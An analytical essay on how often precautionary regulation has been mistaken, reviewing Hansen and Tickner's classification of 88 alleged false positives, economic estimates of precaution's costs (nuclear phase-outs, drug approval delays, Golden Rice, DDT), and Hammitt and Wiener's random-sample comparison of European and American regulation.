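For a 2007 article, Hansen and colleagues compiled a list of 88 alleged false positives. Unlike the cataloguers, they applied one stated definition to every case, and only four remained as regulatory false positives. Hansen and Tickner accept these four in a later chapter that retells the study for the European Environment Agency. Hansen and colleagues concluded that worry about false positives is not a reasonable argument against using the precautionary principle in future, a much stronger claim than their evidence can support.

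### How the researchers found and judged the cases

The researchers searched for published claims of overreaction, using terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, companies, campaign groups and think tanks. Much of the list came from a few books. *Facts Versus Fears* is a source for 28 of the 88 entries. Another 15 come from Steven Milloy's *Junk Science Judo*, published in 2001 by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

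The researchers then checked each case against their definition of a regulatory false positive, which requires both a regulatory measure and high confidence, reached later, that the risk did not exist. Bans, restrictions and compulsory labels counted as measures, but commissioning more research or putting a substance on a list of chemicals of concern did not.

To judge the science, the researchers started with reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. If they found no recent review, they turned to national agencies and academies, and then to articles in scientific journals. When expert bodies disagreed, the researchers rejected the claim that a case was a false positive unless most scientists in the field accepted an explanation for the disagreement.

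Relying on official reviews made it harder for the researchers to pick studies that suited them. But it also made "harmless" verdicts rare, because expert bodies seldom declare anything safe and often ask for more research.

Hansen and Tickner were inconsistent about what counted as a regulatory measure. They included the FDA's slowness to approve food irradiation, but wrote in a footnote that the long halt in American nuclear reactor orders could be discounted because the moratorium was only de facto.

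### The result by category

| Category | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved ("the jury is still out") | 32 | Mobile phones, acrylamide, electric blankets |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, PCBs, radon in houses |
| Never regulated | 11 | MMR vaccine, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Risk too narrowly defined | 7 | Nuclear power, hair dyes and cancer |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat, Alar |
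| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, corn blight |

These totals come from a new count of the entries in the 2013 chapter. The chapter's text gives only approximate shares for the two largest groups.

Critics had dismissed many of the "real risks" too quickly. Wildavsky and others, for example, had argued that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. A federal research programme reported in 1996 that most forests showed no known damage, but that acid rain had harmed some very sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the east.

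The "too narrowly defined" category is less convincing. Critics had said that the risk of reactor accidents did not justify a halt in building nuclear plants. Hansen and Tickner replied that radioactive waste was also a danger, and that high costs had driven utilities away from nuclear power even before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The high costs are a good reason to doubt that precaution stopped the industry, but they are not evidence that nuclear plants endangered health.

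Cases in the "never regulated" category can still do a lot of damage. Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, is one of the 11. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 1983 because of lawsuits over birth defects, although studies found no link and the FDA had not banned it. American women went without a useful drug for 30 years, until the FDA approved a new version with the same ingredients. The category also includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did cause serious infections.

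Some of the 88 entries also overlap. Dioxin, Agent Orange and the contaminated town of Times Beach count as three real risks, although dioxin was the main worry in all three. The herbicide 2,4,5-T, the source of the dioxin in Agent Orange, is listed as unresolved. Passive smoking appears once for each of three diseases. Global warming is one entry and counts the same as asbestos in hair dryers.

### Cox's objection and the reply

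Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the idea of testing precaution against past cases but objected to the researchers' method. He argued that they had used loose criteria to call uncertain risks real "even when no real or potential harm has actually been demonstrated". Sometimes they had treated a statistical association as proof of a cause, or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as the true value. In other cases they had relied on the absence of a known safe dose, or on the fact that a company had contaminated its own product. Cox suggested that the researchers might have found so few false positives because these criteria allowed them to classify nonexistent risks as real.

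The chapter's criteria support part of his complaint. A case counts as a false positive only if there is high confidence that the risk was absent, but it counts as a real risk if there was a hazard and some exposure, with no minimum level of confidence or size of harm. Benzene in Perrier water qualifies as a real risk because benzene causes leukaemia and people drank the water. The criteria don't require evidence that the traces in a bottle could have made a noticeable number of people ill.

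The researchers published a response in the same issue of the journal, and the 2013 chapter returns to the problem of subjectivity. Hansen and Tickner concede that other people might classify some cases differently, and that deciding whether a risk is real is partly a policy judgement. They say that they made their method as transparent as possible so that others could repeat it, and that they are confident in the main result because they examined so many cases. (For the reasons behind individual verdicts, they refer readers to Hansen's 2004 master's thesis.)

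A large number of cases reduces the effect of occasional mistakes in either direction but, as Cox argued, not the effect of a rule that pushes doubtful cases the same way each time. His criticism is also limited, because a case whose risk turns out to be unproven is unresolved, and becomes a false positive only if there is also good evidence of safety.

### Times Beach, monosodium glutamate and Tris

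Cox objected to using assumed exposures, such as children swallowing contaminated soil, as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. Times Beach in Missouri is the best-known case of dioxin in soil. In the early 1970s, waste oil containing dioxin was sprayed on the town's streets to keep the dust down. According to EBSCO, the soil in some places contained 100 to 300 parts per billion of dioxin, at a time when the CDC considered anything above one part per billion a possible danger to health. In 1983 the federal government spent $36 million to buy the town and move more than 2,000 people out.

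Eight years later Vernon Houk, a senior CDC official, called the evacuation an overreaction. In the Los Angeles Times article *Dioxin Risk at Times Beach Was Low, Official Now Says*, he said newer data showed "we should not be that concerned". *Dioxin Joins List of Costly False Alarms* (Adler, 1991), an opinion column by an analyst at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, made the same argument against the EPA.

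Other experts disagreed. KPBS (2010) quoted Cohen, a scientist who had served on a National Academy of Sciences committee on dioxin, as saying that research had established that high exposures at places like Times Beach endangered health. He thought the effect of everyday doses was still uncertain. Houk was talking about low doses and Cohen about high ones, so both may be right. The label "real risk" is defensible for the worst streets, but it doesn't show that the government needed to empty the whole town.

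Later soil tests can't settle that either. Salter's *No health risk found in Mo. state park soil* (2012) reported that the EPA had found no significant risk for visitors to the park that replaced Times Beach. By then, according to the EPA's *A Town, a Flood, and Superfund*, an incinerator had treated 37,234 tons of contaminated material from the town.

Monosodium glutamate (MSG), a flavour enhancer, is a clearer example of the problem Cox described. Hansen and Tickner list it as a real risk. Concern began in 1968, when a doctor wrote to a medical journal about numbness and palpitations after eating in Chinese restaurants. Soon afterwards, experiments found brain damage in newborn mice given large doses. In 1995 a scientific panel told the FDA that some people may have mild, short-lived symptoms after taking three grams or more without food. A typical serving of food with added MSG contains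 less than half a gram, and controlled trials have not produced the symptoms consistently. MSG is a real risk if that means only that some dose affects somebody, but this definition is broad enough to include table salt. "Unresolved" would be a fairer label, and "never regulated" would also fit, since the FDA never restricted MSG in ordinary food.

Hansen and Tickner wrongly list Tris as an alarm on which regulators took no action. Tris was a flame retardant that textile companies put in children's pyjamas to meet federal fire-safety rules. In February 1977 the National Cancer Institute published early results showing that it caused cancer in rats and mice, according to an official letter to Senator Max Baucus held by the Reagan Library. An environmental group petitioned for a ban the same month. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) banned the sale of treated children's clothing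 on 7 April, and CPSC (1977) extended the ban to uncut fabric and to garments that people had bought but not yet washed.

The ban was short-lived in its original form. The textile company Springs Mills sued to stop the CPSC from enforcing it (Chapman, *Springs Mills, Inc. v. Consumer Product Safety Com'n*, 1977), and a CBS broadcast of 24 June, which Retro Report includes, announced that the ban had been overturned. But the CPSC continued to act against individual sellers. In August it won an order permanently barring a department-store group from selling treated clothes (CPSC, *Court Enjoins Federated Department Stores, Inc. From Selling Tris-Treated Children's Clothing*, 1977), and in January 1978 the government obtained a warrant to seize treated sleepwear (Gordon, *Memorandum Opinion*).

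Given the ban, Tris belongs among the real risks, since it caused cancer in two species and children wore it against their skin. It might also qualify as a risk-risk trade-off, because it was used to protect children from burns. None of the three disputed entries, including Tris, is a false positive, so correcting the errors in the list would leave the count of false positives at four.

### Five unresolved cases on later evidence

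The 32 unresolved cases matter more to the result, because new research can show any of them to be a false positive or a real risk. The 2013 chapter used evidence up to about 2011, and five of the best-known cases now look different, or at least clearer.

| Case | Later evidence | Government measures | Best category now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | A 2024 review for the World Health Organization found that they probably do not cause brain cancer | Few aimed at cancer; France banned phone advertising to children under 14 in 2010 | Never regulated, in most countries |
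| Teflon chemicals | The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified PFOA as carcinogenic to humans in 2023 | Bans and limits on PFOA | Real risk |
| Silicone breast implants | A 1999 report from the US Institute of Medicine found no good evidence that they cause autoimmune disease | The FDA restricted them from 1992 to 2006 | Regulatory false positive, for the original fear |
| Acrylamide in food | It causes cancer in animals, but studies of people's diets are inconsistent | European rules since 2018 require food companies to keep levels down | Unresolved |
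| Genetically modified crops | A 2016 report from the US National Academies found no sound evidence that food from them is less safe | The European Union approved no new crops from 1998 to 2004 and requires labels | Regulatory false positive, for food safety |

The Teflon entry came from a 2004 list of "unfounded" scares by the American Council on Science and Health, which also published *Facts Versus Fears*. The council had a point about frying pans, since the finished coating contains very little PFOA, the chemical used to make it. But it was wrong to dismiss PFOA itself, which contaminated the drinking water of people near the factories.

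Breast implants are hard to classify because the study's rules conflict. The study defines a false positive by the risk that regulators "originally suspected", which in 1992 was mainly autoimmune disease, so by that definition the case is a false positive. But the researchers also set aside cases where critics had looked at only one of several dangers. That rule would exclude implants because they can cause a rare lymphoma, particularly textured ones, which the FDA first warned about in 2011. The definition should take priority here, because regulators did not restrict implants in 1992 to prevent a cancer they had not yet recognised. The restriction may still have been reasonable at the time, since the manufacturers had not supplied adequate safety data.

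The environmental and health concerns about genetically modified crops also need to be judged separately. Weeds that resist herbicides have become a serious problem for farmers who grow herbicide-tolerant crops, so some of the environmental worries were real. The fear that the food would make people ill has much less support. The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental campaigners, complained in a comment for the Cambridge Network that listing these crops as unresolved looked like an activist's "knee-jerk reaction". The complaint is fair about food, although the Alliance wrongly said in the same comment that the study had listed the MMR vaccine as unresolved.

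Two of the five cases therefore become false positives, one becomes a real risk, one becomes an unregulated alarm and one keeps its original classification. These five cases were famous and heavily researched, so they are a poor guide to the other 27. Questions such as whether night lights cause leukaemia are unlikely to attract as much research funding.

### Why four in 88 is not an error rate

Four false positives among 88 cases is 4.5 per cent. They make up 12.5 per cent of the 32 cases that the study classed as either real risks or false positives. After the re-scoring, and with MSG and Tris moved to better categories, there are six false positives and 29 real risks, so false positives make up 17 per cent of the cases with a clear answer. If all 32 of the original unresolved risks proved harmless and governments had regulated them all, there would be 36 false positives among the 88 cases,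 or 41 per cent.

The 88 cases are a list of complaints, so none of these figures is an error rate for precaution. To calculate one, researchers would need a list of precautionary measures and a count of the mistakes among them. If governments had taken 1,000 precautionary measures and critics had noticed every mistake, four mistakes would mean an error rate of 0.4 per cent. If critics had noticed only one mistake in ten, there would be 40 mistakes and a rate of 4 per cent. With only 100 measures, the same assumptions give rates of 4 and 40 per cent. The study has no information on how many measures governments took or how many mistakes critics missed.

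The bias could run in either direction. Critics choose cases they believe were mistakes, which should make false positives more common in their lists than among regulations in general. But they write about famous products, mostly American ones, so a popular book about health scares is unlikely to include a needless restriction on an obscure industrial chemical or a product that a company abandoned because it expected a ban.

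The study also cannot show that false positives are rarer than false negatives, because the researchers did not search for false negatives in the same way. A fair comparison would start with published complaints that governments had done too little and require the same high confidence that each harm was real, a standard some of those complaints would fail to meet.

The study does establish that critics' catalogues are unreliable evidence of over-regulation. Even after the re-scoring, real risks outnumber false positives by almost five to one in a list of cases that critics had called overreactions. Hansen and Tickner suggest that some of the complaints were part of an industry strategy to undermine precaution. Leaked documents describe such strategies, but a complaint made for bad motives can still be correct.

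Hansen and Tickner also suggest that false positives are rare because governments have tried hard to avoid them. Agencies know that companies may sue, and American courts have demanded so much evidence that rules can take years. This explanation is plausible, given what happened to the benzene limit and the asbestos ban, but it weakens their conclusion about future use of the precautionary principle. If regulators made few mistakes because they demanded strong evidence, they would probably make more once they accepted weaker evidence. The extra mistakes might well be worth the harm prevented, but a count of past errors under a stricter standard of evidence cannot show how many there would be.

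False positives are not always easy to correct, either. Hansen and Tickner argue that the effects of false positives may be more short-term than those of false negatives because regulators can quickly discover that a measure was unnecessary. The swine flu programme did end within months, but the warning label on saccharin lasted 23 years.

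## Economic estimates of what excessive precaution has cost

Hansen and Tickner's count leaves out cases where a precaution against a real hazard did more harm than it prevented. To find these cases, economists estimate what happened to people after a restriction and what would have happened without it. They have tried this for nuclear power, medicines and genetically modified rice, among other things, and the results depend heavily on what they assume would have happened otherwise.

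### Risk-risk trade-offs

In *Risk Versus Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) examined nine cases of risk-risk trade-offs, including oestrogen therapy for menopause and driving licences for the elderly. They distinguished the "target risk", which a measure is meant to reduce, from the "countervailing risk", which it creates. If the countervailing risk is larger, the measure is an error even though the hazard was real.

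Airbags illustrate how to weigh the lives a precaution saves against the deaths it causes. According to American figures cited in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998), driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. The passenger-side airbags had saved only about five people for each child killed, and most of those saved were adults. A weaker airbag would kill fewer children but save fewer adults. A "smart" airbag that protected both groups better would be what Wiener calls a risk-superior option.

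Wiener thinks regulators neglect countervailing risks because each agency is responsible for only some dangers and hears mostly from the loudest interest groups. But he was "almost sure" that thirty years of risk regulation had helped more than it had hurt, and he warned that people exaggerate some trade-offs. For example, removing asbestos endangers the workers who do it, but only the danger beyond what they would face in their next best job should count.

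Regulation can also have good side effects. Limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust reduced air pollution, and also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, by Rascoff and Revesz, argues that analysts look hard for countervailing risks and ignore such benefits, which biases their conclusions against regulation.

### Nuclear power after Fukushima

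Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident of March 2011 and burned imported fossil fuels instead. Electricity prices rose by up to 38 per cent in some regions. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, compared regions where prices rose a lot with regions where they rose less. Where electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the 21 largest cities, which had 28 per cent of the population. If the effect was the same elsewhere, the national figure would be about 4,600.

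Neidell and colleagues concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident. That is the wrong comparison for judging the decision, because closing reactors in 2012 could only prevent accidents after the one in 2011, and the study does not estimate how many. Also, most of the deaths attributed to the accident came from the evacuation, which was another precaution. When the study appeared in a journal in 2021, its abstract no longer included the comparison.

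The government also urged people to save electricity, and Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found in *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023) that these campaigns increased deaths on very hot days. This makes it hard to say how many of the winter deaths were due to prices alone. But the campaigns were also a response to the loss of nuclear power, so the deaths they caused should be included in the shutdown's death toll.

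Germany closed ten of its 17 reactors between 2011 and 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict how much electricity each remaining power station would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of that, and gas and imports replaced most of the rest.

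Using each plant's reported emissions, they estimated that the additional air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They valued each life at $7.9 million, so the deaths accounted for $8.7 billion of the total annual cost of $12.2 billion. Carbon emissions accounted for another $1.8 billion, although power stations in the European Union share a cap on emissions, so some of the extra German carbon may have displaced emissions elsewhere. Less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents were worth only $0.2 billion.

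These figures are less precise than they look. A second method, based on pollution monitors near the plants, put the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion, about half the first estimate, partly because it counted only people living within 20 kilometres. Valuing a life at $3 million lowers the total to $6.4 billion. The journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis 2022), gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

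The closures could still justify such a cost if they prevented a large enough risk of a catastrophic accident. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the policy would cost about $250 billion over 21 years, assuming that the reactors would otherwise have run for up to ten more years. They put the cost of an accident like Fukushima at up to $750 billion. At those figures, the closures would break even only if the chance of such an accident in Germany during those years was one in three. The worldwide accident rate that they cite implies a chance of 1 per cent or less for a fleet of Germany's size. Even with the lowest estimate of €3 billion a year, an accident with a 1 per cent chance would have to cost more than €6 trillion, about twice what the German economy produced in 2017.

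Defenders of the phase-out reply that renewables replaced the reactors. Energy Transition's *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019) accuses critics of rewriting history when they assume that Germany would have built as much wind and solar power with the reactors still running. Jarvis and colleagues tested this by assuming that the phase-out added 30 terawatt-hours of renewable electricity a year by the end of the period, which lowered their estimate of its annual cost from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. *Nuclear phase-out can we catch up on CO2 emissions?* compares Germany with a weighted combination of similar countries and finds that its excess fossil emissions had disappeared by 2023, though this does not undo the deaths from coal smoke in earlier years such as 2013.

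Part of the estimated cost of Germany's decision after Fukushima should be attributed to an older policy. Germany had agreed around 2000 to close all its reactors by about 2022, and Angela Merkel's government had only recently extended their lives when the accident happened. Under the original plan, some of the older reactors would have closed in the 2010s anyway. Nuclear waste was another motive for closing the reactors, and Hansen and Tickner counted nuclear power among the risks that critics had defined too narrowly.

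*The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, a report by the campaign group WePlanet, attributes 19,200 premature deaths to the closure of all 17 reactors. That figure is probably too high, because it assumes that coal replaced 98 per cent of the lost electricity, whereas Jarvis and colleagues found that gas and imports replaced a substantial share. The report's central finding is still persuasive. Germany's fear of nuclear accidents was reasonable, but closing reactors before coal plants probably killed several thousand people.

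### Delays in approving medicines

The United States narrowly avoided approving thalidomide, which led Congress to tighten the drug laws in 1962. Companies now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and could no longer start selling it just because the FDA had failed to object in time. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used earlier data to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. He found that the actual number was less than half as many, about 16 a year instead of about 40. He accepted that the law kept some useless drugs off the market, but calculated that consumers lost more from the missing drugs, with a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on everything they spent on medicines.

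The number of new drugs was already falling before 1962, and fell in other countries too, which is the main weakness in attributing the American decline to regulation. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain. Between the early and late 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. On this evidence, regulation caused a large part of the American decline, but by no means all of it. The number of new drugs is also a poor measure of their value, since one new antibiotic is worth more than ten copies of an existing sedative.

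Dale Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, estimated that per decade, FDA delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 American deaths, while being more cautious than foreign regulators saved perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 lives. Much of the estimated loss came from a few important drugs, especially beta blockers, which reduce deaths after heart attacks. The pharmacologist William Wardell had argued in the 1970s that one of them, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors were already using practolol, and they found that it could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen. Its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Wardell was right about the value of beta blockers, but approving practolol would have exposed American patients to the kind of harm that drug regulators exist to prevent.

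A 1992 change in the law provides a better test of the harm from slow drug review. Drug companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that quicker access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even if faster review caused all the harm from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons, the estimated loss was at most 56,000 years. However, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Adding reviewers reduced delay without lowering the standard of evidence, but the deadlines may have made reviewers hurry.

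The right standard probably differs between diseases, so a single estimate of whether the FDA is too cautious would hide too much caution for some diseases and too little for others. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how much risk of approving a useless drug a regulator should accept, given the harm done by each kind of error. The usual limit is 2.5 per cent. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has few treatments, they recommended about 24 to 28 per cent. For prostate cancer, they recommended 1.2 to 1.5 per cent, which is stricter than the usual limit.

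### The AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021

Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine on 11 March 2021 after reports of blood clots. More than a dozen other European countries soon did the same, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain on 15 March. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most countries resumed vaccination.

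German officials had found seven cases of a rare clot in the veins of the brain among 1.6 million vaccinated people, when they would have expected about one. The danger was real, but it amounted to roughly one case per 230,000 people during an epidemic that was killing thousands of Europeans every day. *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2 and enhance mortality from COVID-19 disease* (Faranda et al., 2021) uses an epidemic model to compare France and Italy with and without an interruption. In the model, the extra COVID-19 deaths greatly exceeded the deaths from clots, even under pessimistic assumptions about the vaccine. The model is rough, and countries could use most of the delayed doses later, so the number of deaths from a few days' pause is very uncertain.

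The suspension may have done more damage to confidence. In YouGov polls taken that month, majorities in Germany, France and Spain thought the vaccine unsafe. Defenders of the pause may be right that ignoring the clots would have reduced trust in regulators even more, but regulators could have published the cases and kept vaccinating older people.

Age was the most important factor. In April 2021 the Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studies risk communication, compared the vaccine's serious harms with the intensive-care admissions it would prevent over 16 weeks at a low infection rate.

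| Age | Intensive-care admissions prevented per 100,000 people | Serious clotting harms per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 |

On these figures, stopping the vaccine for people in their twenties was sensible if they could get another one, and stopping it for people in their sixties was a mistake. Until early March, Germany had done almost the opposite, reserving the vaccine for people under 65 because the trials had included few older volunteers. Denmark later dropped AstraZeneca's vaccine altogether. It had a better case for doing so than countries with a severe outbreak, because it had little infection and other vaccines on the way.

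### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition*, estimated that India had lost more than 1.4 million years of healthy life because of a ten-year delay in introducing the rice. They assumed that farmers could otherwise have begun growing it in the early 2000s, and they attributed the delay to opposition and regulation.

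But the rice was not ready then. Scientists announced the first version in 2000, but it contained so little beta-carotene that they developed a much richer one, published in 2005. A leading candidate yielded less than local varieties in Philippine field trials, so breeders had to switch to another. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover made this argument in *Disembedding Grain* (2017) and concluded that critics were wrong to blame activists for the delay. They have a good case for most of the years Wesseler and Zilberman counted, though strict regulation probably also made the breeding slower and more expensive.

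The size of the benefit is uncertain too. Stein, Sachdev and Qaim (2006), in *Potential Impact and Cost-Effectiveness of Golden Rice*, estimated that Golden Rice could remove about 9 to 59 per cent of India's burden of vitamin A deficiency, depending on how many people ate it and how well their bodies used it. Other measures can also help. In the Philippines, deficiency among young children fell without Golden Rice from about 40 per cent in 2003 to 15 per cent in 2008.

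The evidence that precaution has done harm is stronger for recent years, because Golden Rice was by then a usable crop. The Philippines approved commercial planting in 2021, but an appeals court revoked the permit in April 2024, citing a lack of scientific certainty about the rice's effects on health and the environment. By then, regulators in several countries had judged it safe to eat. Nobody has shown how many children the ruling harmed, but there is much less evidence for the hazard the judges feared than for the harm caused by vitamin A deficiency.

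### DDT and malaria

In Michael Crichton's novel *State of Fear* (2004), a character claims that the ban on DDT caused more than fifty million needless deaths. Many critics of environmental regulation have made similar claims, usually without distinguishing between spraying DDT on crops and spraying it on the inside walls of houses to kill the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

The 1972 American ban on DDT ended nearly all agricultural uses but exempted public health. It did not apply in other countries, and American companies could still export DDT. The Stockholm Convention lets countries use DDT against disease-carrying insects. In 1969, three years before the American ban, the World Health Organization abandoned its goal of eradicating malaria worldwide. By then, many programmes had run short of money and mosquitoes were becoming resistant.

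Malaria's resurgence in Sri Lanka, often cited as an example of the harm done by banning DDT, began before the American ban of 1972. Reported cases there fell from nearly three million in 1946 to fewer than 20 in 1963. The government then cut back on spraying because the disease had almost disappeared, and by 1969 there were more than half a million cases. When the government brought DDT back, it worked less well because mosquitoes had become resistant, and in 1977 officials switched to another insecticide. Crop spraying spreads resistance, so bans on agricultural use may have kept DDT effective against malaria for longer.

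South Africa provides much better evidence for the critics. In 1996 its malaria programme replaced DDT with pyrethroids, a newer group of insecticides, partly because of environmental concerns and partly because DDT stained people's walls. *Anopheles funestus resistant to pyrethroid insecticides in South Africa* (Hargreaves and colleagues, 2000) reported that a major malaria mosquito had returned and was surviving in houses sprayed with pyrethroids, but was still susceptible to DDT. Annual cases rose from about 27,000 in 1996 to about 64,600 in 2000, when more than 400 people died. The programme brought back DDT that year, and cases fell to about 26,500 in 2001.

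This is a before-and-after comparison in one country, and other things changed at the same time. Malaria parasites had become resistant to the standard drug, and KwaZulu-Natal, the worst affected province, introduced a more effective treatment in 2001. Neighbouring Mozambique also began spraying houses near the border. The return of DDT therefore doesn't explain all of the recovery, but the resistant mosquitoes make it very likely that dropping it contributed to the epidemic. South Africa reversed the decision after four years, which was possible only because DDT was still legal for that purpose.

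### Predicted and actual costs of regulation

Supporters of precaution have their own evidence that governments and companies systematically overestimate the cost of a rule before it takes effect. In 1974 the United States set a strict workplace limit on vinyl chloride, the cancer-causing gas used to make PVC. A review by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), found that the industry had spent about a quarter of the roughly $1 billion forecast. Companies had learned to seal their equipment and recover gas they used to waste.

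The vinyl chloride rule is a famous success, so it may be unusual. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared predicted and actual costs for 28 rules, most of them American. The predictions of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three. *Ex-post Estimates of Costs to Business of EU Environmental Legislation* (Frans Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2006), a study for the European Commission, found that predictions were often about twice the actual cost.

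Total costs were below forecast partly because companies find cheaper methods once they have to comply. Regulators also get many of their figures from the companies, which have a reason to exaggerate. But Harrington and colleagues found that predictions of the cost per unit of pollution removed were often close, and were too low about as often as too high. They found that total costs were below forecast largely because the rules removed less pollution than regulators had expected, sometimes because companies did not comply. In those cases, the benefits were smaller too.

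*Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), a US Office of Management and Budget review of 47 rules, found that agencies had overestimated benefits more often than costs. The review was written by the White House office responsible for restraining regulation, then run by John Graham, co-editor of *Risk Versus Risk*. Neither collection was a random sample, since researchers can study only rules that someone has gone back to check, and governments may have dropped the rules that would have cost the most.

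These studies also measure mainly what companies spend to comply. An economist can compare a company's bill for better seals with the forecast, but there is no bill for a drug that a firm never developed or for a winter death in an unheated flat. Predictions of compliance costs can therefore be too high even when governments underestimate how much a ban or a delay will harm the people who lose the product.

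## Random-sample comparisons of precaution in Europe and the United States

To test the popular claim that Europe had become more precautionary than the United States, James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and their colleagues drew 100 risks at random from a long list, and only then looked up how governments had regulated them. Researchers could use the same kind of sampling to count regulatory errors. Most people who have collected cases of such errors already knew how the cases had ended.

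### Vogel's claim that Europe overtook the United States

In 1999 Pascal Lamy, the European Union's trade commissioner, said that Americans allow a product if nobody has proven a risk, while Europeans think it should not be authorised "if there is a chance of risk". Wiener (2003), in *Whose Precaution After All?*, quotes him as an example of what had become conventional wisdom. American officials drew much the same contrast. *The History of Precaution* (Morag-Levine, 2014) reports that John Graham, then in charge of regulatory review at the White House, told European regulators in 2003 that his government considered the precautionary principle "a mythical concept, perhaps like a unicorn".

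David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, argues in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) that American rules on health, safety and the environment were generally stricter than European ones between 1960 and 1990, and that the reverse has been true since. He summarised the evidence in an essay of the same title in The Regulatory Review (2012). In the earlier period the United States was stricter on pesticides, car exhaust, new drugs and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Later the European Union went further on hormones in beef, antibiotics in animal feed, genetically modified crops, industrial chemicals and climate change.

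Vogel gives three reasons for the change. European voters became more alarmed about risks than American voters. Republicans in Congress turned against environmental regulation in the 1990s, while European conservatives often supported it. American courts and agencies demanded stricter risk assessment to avoid false positives, while European officials adopted the precautionary principle after a series of false negatives.

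People often call this the "flip-flop" hypothesis, but only some of Vogel's examples are flip-flops. As Morag-Levine points out, Vogel claims that the two sides changed places only on risks that the United States had regulated first, such as toxic chemicals. Neither side had strict rules on climate change or genetically modified food before 1990, so the United States was not ahead of Europe on those risks.

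Vogel's examples are well documented, but he chose them because they were prominent, and other examples can lead to a different conclusion. Wiener and Rogers compared hormones in beef, where Europe was stricter, with mad cow disease in donated blood, where the United States was stricter. They concluded that neither side was more precautionary in general.

### How the researchers drew and scored 100 risks

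Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tested an earlier version of Vogel's claim, which he had published in 2001 and 2003. They measured relative precaution, meaning which of the two sides regulated a given risk earlier and more strictly. They worked in four steps:

1. They collected 403 lists of risks from 252 publications, mostly academic studies of how people perceive danger. The lists had 11,992 entries.
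2. They removed entries about other parts of the world and a few that were too vague to study, such as "lifestyle". They then merged entries that meant the same thing, which left 2,878 risks.
3. They drew 100 of these at random.
4. They searched for laws and regulations on each of the 100 in the United States and western Europe, and judged which side was stricter in every year from 1970 to 2004.

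*The Reality of Precaution* (Fabry and Garbasso, 2014), which summarizes a later book from the same project, lists most of the sample. The sample includes smog, smoking, formaldehyde and drink-driving, but also sake, roller coasters, rodeo performing and termites.

For each year, the researchers scored a risk +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter and 0 if the rules were equally strict or the researchers could not tell. A side that regulated first automatically counted as stricter until the other caught up. The researchers also rated their confidence in each score from 0 to 3, multiplied the score by this rating and rescaled the result to lie between −1 and +1.

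Suppose neither Europe nor the United States regulates a glue solvent in 1970. The United States limits it in 1975. Europe adopts the same limit in 1985 and tightens it in 1995. The researchers find little information about European rules in the 1970s and early 1980s, so they have low confidence that the United States was stricter between 1975 and 1985.

| Years | Rules | Score each year | Confidence | Weighted score each year |
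|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1974 | None | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1975–1984 | American limit only | −1 | 1 | −0.33 |
| 1985–1994 | Same limit on both sides | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1995–2004 | Stricter European limit | +1 | 3 | +1 |

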